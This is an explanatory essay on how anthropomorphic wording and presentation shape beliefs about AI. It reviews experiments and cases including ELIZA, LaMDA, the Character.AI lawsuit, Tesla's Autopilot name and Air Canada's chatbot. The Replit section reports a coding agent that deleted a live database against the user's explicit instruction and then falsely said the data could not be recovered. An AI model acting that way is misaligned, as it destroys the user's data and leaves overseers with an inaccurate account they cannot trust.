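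A more important gap in the study is that the researchers never asked participants whether AI thinks, understands or feels, the beliefs that most worry critics of this language. The closest question was about blame. On average, participants held the AI less responsible than the user or the developer both before and after reading, and the wording made no apparent difference. Participants who read the plain version also saw some mental language, because one answer on the reading test for both versions was that OpenAI's new models had introduced "an in-depth reasoning process".

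### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how videos about large language models (LLMs) affect the mental capacities people attribute to them. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The machine video explained how an LLM predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses and gave tips. The companion video presented LLMs as friends. The researchers based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, but the companion video went well beyond the intentional stance, which doesn't require anyone to believe that a machine cares about people.

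Participants then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues grouped together capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. The "emotional" group included having intentions and being self-aware, and the "cognitive" group included remembering and doing computations.

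| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. Its viewers still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, much as people in surveys rate ChatGPT far lower on feeling than on thinking. The cognitive ratings also partly reflect competence, because a person can think that a program is excellent at computation without thinking that it has a mind. The five-minute machine video, which explained how a model predicts words, did not lower ratings below those of people who saw no video.

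The companion video's narrator claimed that talking to an LLM is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ended by describing LLMs as "social and intelligent beings". The video also showed the LLM as a robot, while the other two showed it as a labelled box, so we can't attribute the companion video's effect to wording alone. The survey instructions told viewers to answer from their experience and from what they had just learned in the video, so some may simply have repeated what they had heard. Repetition can't explain the whole effect, because it remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Viewers seem to have drawn further conclusions of their own.

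Seeing more of a mind in LLMs was not associated with trusting them more. People who watched the tool video trusted LLMs' outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 on a seven-point scale). The tool video's viewers were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted, as might be expected, since the video was full of tips. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than people who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48), although Tully and colleagues had suggested that explaining AI could make it less appealing.

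Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and its effect was not detectably different from that in the first experiment. Overall ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over the nine months between experiments, while emotional ratings barely changed. The researchers suggest that cognitive ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with the technology.

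The new participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented LLM, Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of them contradicted themselves. For example, one answer first said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned. The companion video changed what people believed about LLMs, but participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with little difference between the videos.

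People who watched the machine video agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones. That drop of 30 percentage points compares with 23 points for all participants together. Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking of an LLM as a machine may help people stay alert. This could be useful in practice if inconsistent answers are more often wrong, but it did not help people identify the right answer in the experiment, because half of the inconsistent answers were correct.

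Using Theta may also have weakened the companion video's effect. Some participants rated LLMs' capacities before using Theta to answer the questions, and others did so afterwards. Among the companion video's viewers, cognitive ratings averaged 5.83 for those who hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 for those who had. The tool video's viewers showed a similar difference, but there was no clear difference across all groups combined, so this result needs repeating. Emotional ratings did not fall, perhaps because a few bad answers can persuade someone that a chatbot knows less than they thought but are not much evidence about whether it feels anything.

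### Telling people that an AI is autonomous or sentient

McCarthy wanted engineers to credit a machine with one mental quality without assuming that it has others. LaCroix and colleagues doubted that the public can do this. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which covers four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

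In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Corion acts independently and sets its own goals. In their version, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The other half read that it could never switch itself on. In the second experiment, some participants read that Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze, and others read that it felt nothing.

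These descriptions had very large effects on ratings of Corion's mind, which combined thinking and feeling on a scale from 0 to 100. The autonomous Corion scored about 28 points higher than the one that could not act alone, and the sentient Corion scored about 45 points higher than the one that felt nothing. Much of the difference only shows that people had read the description, since most readers will agree that a character can feel pleasure if the story says it does.

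People also credited Corion with qualities the description hadn't mentioned. Those who read only that it was autonomous rated it about 30 points higher on sentience, and those who read only that it was sentient rated it about 37 points higher on autonomy. LaCroix and colleagues' worry is therefore well founded, at least for an unfamiliar machine with no other description. A customer who hears that a company's agent "sets its own goals" may well conclude that it can also be happy or upset.

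The inference was much weaker in the third and fourth experiments, where everyone read both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. After accounting for what people had read about sentience, autonomy explained only about 2% of the remaining variation in sentience ratings. So when a description stated plainly that an autonomous machine could not feel, most readers seem to have accepted it.

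Pauketat and colleagues also asked about threat, moral concern and policy. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI in general as slightly more harmful, and describing it as either autonomous or sentient made them somewhat more concerned about how people treat AI. The autonomous description had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested it. The sentient description raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the last. The researchers suggest that the release of ChatGPT between the experiments may have mattered, but the effects were small, and chance could also explain why they changed direction. One of the questions was about banning AI-enhanced humans, which has no clear connection to an office assistant's feelings.

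### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers changed | What moved | What did not clearly move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | One label | Human-likeness, and trust in some tasks | Ability compared with a human |
| Hou and colleagues | Verbs and sentence structure | Nothing clearly | Opinions on blame, jobs, safety and society |
| Chen and colleagues | Claims and pictures as well as wording | Mental-capacity ratings and trust | Overall reliance on answers |
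| Pauketat and colleagues | Stated facts about an invented AI | Ratings of mind, and moral concern a little | Support for bans |

One explanation for these results is that people's beliefs about AI depend on what they are told, not on how it is worded. The companion video and the stories about Corion contained claims about what an AI is like, and people's beliefs moved towards those claims. The warning about AI's dangers also contained claims, and it changed people's opinions. Changing only the verbs had no clear effect. Perhaps readers are so used to hearing that a computer "thinks" that they take it to mean much the same as "processes", just as they don't take it literally when someone says a car "refuses" to start.

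But the experiments also measured different things. Hou and colleagues asked about blame, jobs and policy, while Chen and colleagues asked about minds. Pauketat and colleagues found that people can come to see more of a mind in an AI without much change in their views on policy. In their first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its mind by 1.47 standard deviations, a huge effect for psychology, but raised support for bans by only 0.12, which could easily have been chance. So even if human-like verbs did make people see more of a mind in LLMs, Hou's team might not have detected it with the questions they asked.

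How much people already know probably matters too. Langer and colleagues gave their participants little information besides the label, and they predict that labels will matter less when people know how well a system works. Hou's participants read several pages about the systems, and 89% had used a chatbot. Most of Chen's participants had also used ChatGPT, but nearly four in five had never heard of Replika. The companion video may have been the first time many of them heard of people using LLMs as friends, and people's opinions are easier to influence when the subject is new to them.

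All these experiments measured the effect of a single session, and nobody checked whether it lasted until the next day. By 2026 nearly everyone in the United States had been hearing for years that AI thinks, learns and understands, including the participants who read plainly worded articles. Comparing them with the other group therefore shows only the effect of a few more pages of such language, and tells us little about the effect of years of it. Repeated exposure may have a larger effect than a single session, or the effect may fade as people stop noticing the words or learn from using the products that the words mean less than they seemed to. These experiments can't show which of these happens.

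The best-supported conclusion is that claims about AI minds affect what people believe about them. That is enough to criticise an app that advertises a chatbot as caring. None of these experiments changed only the verbs and then asked about minds, so the evidence doesn't show whether "thinks" misleads people when "processes" would not.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the effects of style and content by varying both in the same experiment. Each participant would read a page about one chatbot, written in one of four ways.

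| | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Companion use | It remembers your sister's name and asks how she is | The software stores your sister's name and generates a question about her |
| Office use | It reads your report and decides which figures look wrong | The software processes your report and marks figures that are probably wrong |

Every participant would then rate the chatbot's mental capacities, answer questions about blame, jobs and safety, and decide whether to accept some of its answers. If only content matters, the companion pages would raise the mental-capacity ratings by the same amount in either wording. If style matters too, the pages with human-like wording would raise the ratings for both uses. If Hou's team found no effect because of the questions they asked, the wording would change the mental-capacity ratings but not opinions on policy.

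The experiment would need to be large. A standard calculation shows how many people each wording needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations:

*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>.

For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would be small but could matter across millions of users, *n* is about 1,570, so the experiment would need about 3,140 people in total. It would need more to test whether wording has a larger effect for companions than for office software.

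Testing the effect of years of exposure to a label would require a company's help. The company could show half of its new users a button marked "Thinking" and the other half one marked "Longer processing", with the same model behind both. Researchers would question both groups after a day, a month and a year. The gap between the groups should grow if repetition gradually builds belief in a machine mind, and shrink if experience with the product corrects the first impression. Both groups would still see the word "thinking" in the news and in rival products, so the experiment would probably underestimate the word's full effect.

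Such an experiment can't include wording that has no plain equivalent. For example, replacing "cares about you" with "produces kind messages" would change the claim as well as the style.

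## Cases in which people misjudged what a product could do or who was responsible

Much of the evidence about harm from misjudging a product comes from individual cases, because it would be unethical to assign a teenager to talk to a companion chatbot for ten months, or to give drivers a misleading product name and count the crashes. In each case, the product's name or presentation was only one of several things that could have led someone to misjudge it.

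### Attributing a mind

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a chatbot called ELIZA. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) includes a sample conversation in which a user types "Men are all alike" and the program answers "IN WHAT WAY?" Later the user types "You don't argue with me" and the program replies "WHY DO YOU THINK I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU".

ELIZA produced many of its replies by rearranging the user's own words. Weizenbaum explained this with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". It then tries the templates stored under that keyword, one of which is

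(0 YOU 0 ME),

where each 0 stands for any number of words. This template fits, and it splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule for building the reply is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU),

where 3 stands for the third part, so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way whatever the third part means. It would turn "Thank you for helping me" into "What makes you think I for helping you". If the program finds no keyword, it prints an all-purpose remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

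The setting probably mattered more than the name ELIZA, which Weizenbaum took from the heroine of *Pygmalion*. The program worked best when he first told people to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the knowledge and insight the speaker attributes to the listener.

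IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that people wanted privacy when they used ELIZA. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He found this alarming, but it is weak evidence that she thought the program had a mind, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

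Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, for hateful or discriminatory output. In June 2022 he told The Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient, and he published an edited transcript in which the model's output included the claim that it was a person. Google replied that its reviewers had looked at his evidence and that it did not support his conclusion. The company put him on leave and dismissed him in July, saying he had broken its data security rules.

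Marketing explains little of Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. The model had a technical name, short for "Language Model for Dialogue Applications", and Lemoine was a tester rather than a customer. The model's fluent first-person text and Lemoine's own questions and convictions are likelier causes. Early in the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A model trained to keep up a conversation is likely to respond with agreement. Lemoine also told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist.

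When Lemoine asked LaMDA what gave it joy, its answer included spending time with friends and family, although it had no family. A program trained on human conversation could be expected to give such an answer whether or not it felt anything, so LaMDA's statements about its feelings gave Lemoine little reason to believe it had any, though they don't prove that it had none.

### Attachment

People can become attached to a chatbot without believing, as Lemoine did, that it is sentient. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

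Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), opens by alleging that AI developers deliberately give their systems human-like qualities to "obfuscate between fiction and reality". According to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, the complaint also quotes the company's advertising for characters that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticized the memory feature, saying it "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

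Yet The New York Times reported in 2024 that Setzer knew the chatbot wasn't a real person. If so, he learned nothing new from the site's reminder that characters' statements are made up, and a plainer slogan might not have helped him either. His attachment could have come from the conversations, which he could have at any hour and which the complaint describes as sexualised.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) mentions that the boy had been struggling with his mental health. According to the suit, his decline began soon after he started using the app. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that his mother had taken away his phone because he was acting out and withdrawing from friends, and that he had found a weapon in the house. He may have spent more time with the chatbot because he was becoming more unhappy, and the chatbot may also have made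 him unhappier. The order of events fits both explanations.

The court never had to choose between them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app counted as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, according to the Free Speech Center. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases, without disclosing the terms (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The filings contain no admission of liability. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its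 characters.

A randomised trial can separate some of the causes that are combined in a case like this. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team included Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents in 1997. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

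They found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, was more favourable to voice, reporting that people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the difference in loneliness was only about 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the analysis compared people with the same amount of daily use. Voice itself affected daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people at six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice, which undoes part of the randomisation.

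The link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

The trial is also a poor guide to what happened to Setzer. The average participant was about 40 years old and used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Most had never used a companion app. The trial does weaken the idea that a more human-sounding product must make people more dependent, since the engaging voice held people's attention for longer without a detectable effect on dependence.

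### Overrating autonomy

Tesla's "Autopilot" could steer within a lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers class this as level 2 on a scale of driving automation that goes up to 5.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about what the names of automated driving systems suggest on their own. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes the results. The researchers gave each driver two of five system names, picked at random, without the makers' names or any description, and asked which behaviours would be safe while using the system. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought they could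 take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

About 800 people judged each name, so the standard error of the gap between 48% and 33% is roughly

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 800 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 800) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap is six times that, far too large to put down to chance. Since the researchers assigned the names at random, this is one of the cleanest tests of a product name that anyone has run. It is not perfectly clean, because "Autopilot" was already famous and some drivers must have thought of Tesla and what they had heard about its cars. Nor did the name stand out on every question. IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) lists 37% who thought they could safely keep a foot away from the pedals with Autopilot, and exactly the same share for Cadillac's Super Cruise.

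Once people have driven a car, its design and advertising may affect what they think it can do more than its name does. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot's name suggests self-driving more strongly than Super Cruise's, yet its share was lower, and ProPILOT Assist had by far the lowest share even though its name also includes "pilot". Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, which may account for some of the gap.

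California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The case also covered Tesla's advertising of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

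Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the name "Autopilot" belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". This is close to what LaCroix and colleagues mean by glosslighting. An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it, so a defender can call the name accurate, but many drivers picture an autopilot flying the plane alone.

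The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV softened the proposal and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. The next month, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. By then Tesla had renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

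Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV produced no evidence of real confusion and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. The IIHS name survey is some evidence of confusion, but its participants hadn't seen the warnings. The owners presumably had seen them, and many were still comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

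### Misplacing responsibility

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply stated that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but did not get the reduced fare.

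The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but never explained why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This well-known phrase is his interpretation of the airline's argument, not a quotation from it.

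Rivers called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

The airline's choice of the word "agents" is odd, because a business is normally legally responsible for what its agents tell customers on its behalf. If the chatbot had been Air Canada's agent, as a travel agent can be, that should have weakened the airline's position.

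Human-like presentation doesn't seem to have contributed much to the mistake. Moffatt only had to believe that an airline's website would be right about the airline's fares, which Rivers found reasonable. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was. Air Canada's argument may also have been an attempt to avoid paying rather than a sign of confusion about machine minds.

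*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that wording can make such evasions easier. The phrase "the AI makes a decision" treats a program's output and an institution's decision to act on it as the same thing. It also leaves out the people who chose the training data, the objective, the thresholds and the setting. If a shop says that its refund program "decided" against a customer, he may not think to ask which manager set the limit. Brookings suggests that a law now saying "AI verifies identity" should instead name the contractor that runs the face-matching program and the thresholds it must use.

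As a claim about psychology, this has little support so far. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like wording made no apparent difference to whom people blamed, and Rivers rejected a much bolder version of the idea. But Brookings is mainly concerned with laws and contracts, where words create duties directly. If a statute says only that "the AI" must verify a person's identity, an agency may have nobody to fine, even if everyone involved understands what the software does.

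Clearer wording won't always settle who is responsible. Brookings calls it a misconception that AI systems act independently of the people who build and use them. That judgment is fair for a face-matching program with a fixed threshold. But when an agent chooses its own steps, it may be that no person chose the step that did the damage, and dividing the blame among the developer, the seller and the user is hard.

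### Underrating a system

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to make further changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked what had happened, the agent's reply included the statements that it had "panicked" and that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it with Replit's ordinary restore function.

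News reports repeated that the agent had "panicked", and Business Insider's headline said that it had "lied". "Panicked" is a poor explanation, since nothing suggests that it describes what caused the deletion. The model produced the word afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and people who have deleted something important often write that they panicked. "Lied" is harder to judge. The claim about the data was false, but lying requires knowing the truth, and the model may have had no information about the restore function. Still, the headline could usefully teach readers not to trust an agent's account of its own work, while "generated an inaccurate status message" would have made the error seem minor.

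Both words draw attention to the agent's character rather than its permissions. Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in the model's input, like the traveller's €100 limit when the payment code doesn't enforce it. Replit's software allowed the agent to run destructive commands on live data. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

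So Lemkin overestimated how reliably the agent would follow instructions, and the product's designers underestimated how much damage it could do. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that an observer who learns how a program works thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. ELIZA may have belonged there, but an agent with a password to the live database can do too much damage to be treated as a curio. Agents were still making similar mistakes in late 2026, when one in Gray Swan's tests deleted a file that another team was using.

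People probably underestimate products most often in ways that leave no record. When an office keeps doing work by hand that a program could do well, no one files an incident report or a lawsuit.

### What individual cases can prove about causes

A single case can refute a general rule. Lemoine worked on language models, so technical knowledge doesn't always stop people from seeing a mind in one. A case can also show how a mistake happened if there are records, as when Replit could trace what its agent had been able to access. Cases can't show how common a mistake is, because reporters and lawyers choose the ones that stand out.

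Proving that a name caused a particular mistake is harder still, since it requires knowing what the same person would have done if the product had been called something else. Nobody can observe that, but a randomised survey allows an estimate. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of drivers who think it safe to let go of the wheel when they hear "Autopilot", and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share who think so when they hear another name. If "Autopilot" makes nobody more cautious than the other name would, then among the drivers who think it safe with Autopilot, the share for whom the name made the difference is

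(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>.

If the comparison is with the rival name that had the highest share, 33%, this fraction is (0.48 − 0.33) / 0.48, or about 31%. If it is with "Traffic Jam Assist", which IIHS lists at 21%, the fraction is about 56%. A court that asked whether the name had more likely than not misled a certain driver would therefore get a different answer depending on what it thought Tesla should have called the product. The figures come from people who had heard only a name, so they are much weaker evidence about a driver who has used the system for a year and dismissed its warnings every morning.

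TechCrunch's *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes the California judge's view that the DMV may act against misleading advertising without evidence that it deceived or harmed anyone. Customers suing as a group for their money back face a stricter test. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California buyers sue Tesla together over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not rule on whether the claims were false. The judges objected that the buyers couldn't show they had all been exposed to the same statement on Tesla's website, and someone who never saw it can't have bought the car because of it. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers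 have asked the full court to reconsider the decision.

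## Proposals for clearer terms and labels, and whether they work

Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing only after a regulator threatened to suspend its licences. Some critics of AI language would go further and replace much of the vocabulary, while others would change what journalists write or what appears on the screen. Several governments now make companies tell users that a chatbot isn't human. Researchers have tested few of these ideas.

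### Replacement words

Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, have proposed substitutes for many common AI terms. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they object that wording that makes software sound human oversells it and hides the people who build and use it. Their longer paper with Zukerman, in the journal *First Monday*, sorts such wording into eight categories. The examples in the table come from their guide *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) and from *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, Glessmer's summary of the longer paper.

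| Category | Common wording | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Results of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles | None, since they consider all such wording inaccurate |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor | A description of what the tool does |
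| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Some of the replacements are better than the originals. "The students used ChatGPT" doesn't imply that it helped them. Bender and Inie would call speech recognition "automatic transcription", which is about as short and describes what the software produces.

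Other replacements lose information. Bender and Inie suggest "undesirable output" for "hallucination", but that term also covers a rude reply, and a lawyer needs to know that a program may invent a court case. "Fabricated citation" would make that risk clear without implying that the software perceives anything. Their replacement for "the model consumes data" leaves out who used the data, although they want writers to mention the people involved.

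Bender and Inie admit that "probabilistic automation" doesn't fit everything sold as AI. It leaves out a chess program that follows fixed rules, and it would include a casino's card-shuffling machine. It also doesn't indicate what a system can do. For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym, PUSM, sounds disgusting. Unlike McDermott's neutral "G0034", this name is as loaded as the marketing it replaces, but it disparages the technology instead of promoting it. "Unverified" would also be wrong for an agent whose work a person or another program checks before it takes effect. Bender and Inie ask readers to send them better ideas.

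They also want people to say what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", to focus discussion on people's purposes and not the system's skills. This works for someone choosing software but less well for someone assessing danger, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software is a risk even if nobody has used it for that yet. We need a way to describe what a system can do apart from what people want it for, and "capability" is a fairly modest word for that.

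Bender and Inie concede that their wording can be clunky, but reply that odd phrases become normal if enough people keep using them. That does happen, but people have kept using "artificial intelligence" through 70 years of complaints, some from the field's founders, and it is now the term that laws define and people search for. A newspaper reader who sees "probabilistic automation" may not realise that the article is about ChatGPT.

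There is also little evidence that the new words would change what people believe. Inie and Bender's team had already found in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) that human-like wording made no overall difference to trust. Trust isn't the same as understanding, so the new words might still help people understand the products, but nobody can assume that they do.

DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, raise a more basic difficulty. All language is human, so a chatbot's output will resemble a person's words however carefully we describe it. They also warn that efforts to define what is human can dehumanize some people. For example, saying that a chatbot can't really communicate because it has no voice or facial expression insults people who communicate by typing.

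### Organisations that changed their vocabulary

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, a research and advocacy group in Washington, stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. The center's director described the decision as a writing discipline, not a new taboo, in the essay *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022). She thought people were using the terms in place of the careful descriptions that would let ordinary people understand the technology.

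Part of her case is now out of date. She saw no sign that computers would soon pass for people in Turing's game, and ChatGPT came out eight months later. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who had five-minute typed conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5 judged the model to be the human 73% of the time.

The four rules the centre adopted don't depend on that prediction. Its writers say as exactly as they can what a technology is and how it works, admit what they can't find out because a company or government won't tell them, name the companies involved, and describe people as the ones acting. The second rule is the most original. Under it, the centre would write that employers use software "advertised as having the ability to label workers' emotions", and that the sellers keep the method secret, rather than that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions.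 Readers then learn that the ability is only a claim, which they wouldn't learn if the centre just replaced the word "AI" with another term.

Tucker's fourth rule, that writers should never attribute agency to the technology, is harder to follow now than it was in 2022. When a coding agent deletes a database against its user's instructions, it is accurate to write that the agent deleted it, because neither the user nor the developer did. A second sentence can say who gave the agent access.

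Other groups have followed in part. The magazine Tech Policy Press says in *Choosing Our Words Carefully* that it has "more or less" tried to follow the centre's rules. In January 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group in Washington, published *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, in which Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) ask people to treat generative AI systems as products and to hold their developers liable for harm, as with any dangerous product. Glessmer, who writes about university teaching, similarly plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that somebody is making money from them.

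"Product" is a good word for this purpose because it is familiar, implies a maker, and suggests nothing false about how well the thing works. EPIC's appeal is less successful in recommending "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" over "The chatbot changed its mind". If a user pointed out an arithmetic mistake and the chatbot then gave the right total, the recommended wording would make the correction sound like a fault.

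EPIC's strongest example is of a chatbot asked to explain what happened to it. After the social network X briefly suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok, users asked Grok why and got conflicting answers. Elon Musk then wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". People who think a chatbot can observe and report on its own behaviour will trust such answers too much, and plainer language could protect them in such cases.

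But the appeal also dismisses the idea of highly capable AI as largely an industry story, citing a report that 95% of companies' AI pilots had produced no return. A pilot can fail because a company used a good program badly, so the figure is weak evidence of what the programs can do. Readers who believed this part of the appeal would have been poorly prepared for the AI systems of late 2026.

### Saying exactly what a product does

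The more practical parts of these proposals call for details. Williams and Winters, in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, want policymakers to define the systems they mean instead of calling everything "AI". Brookings notes that responsibility seems clearer when a writer says a company "configured, tested, and deployed" a model with known limitations than when a writer says a system "decided". For most products, a useful description would name the product and its task, and state what it may do without approval, how often it fails, and which company is responsible for the failures.

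The failure rate is the hardest of these to state well, because a single figure can mislead. Suppose the shop tests its refund program on 1,000 old requests, of which employees had correctly approved 900 and refused 100. The program's results might look like this.

| | Program pays | Program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Employees had approved | 870 | 30 |
| Employees had refused | 10 | 90 |

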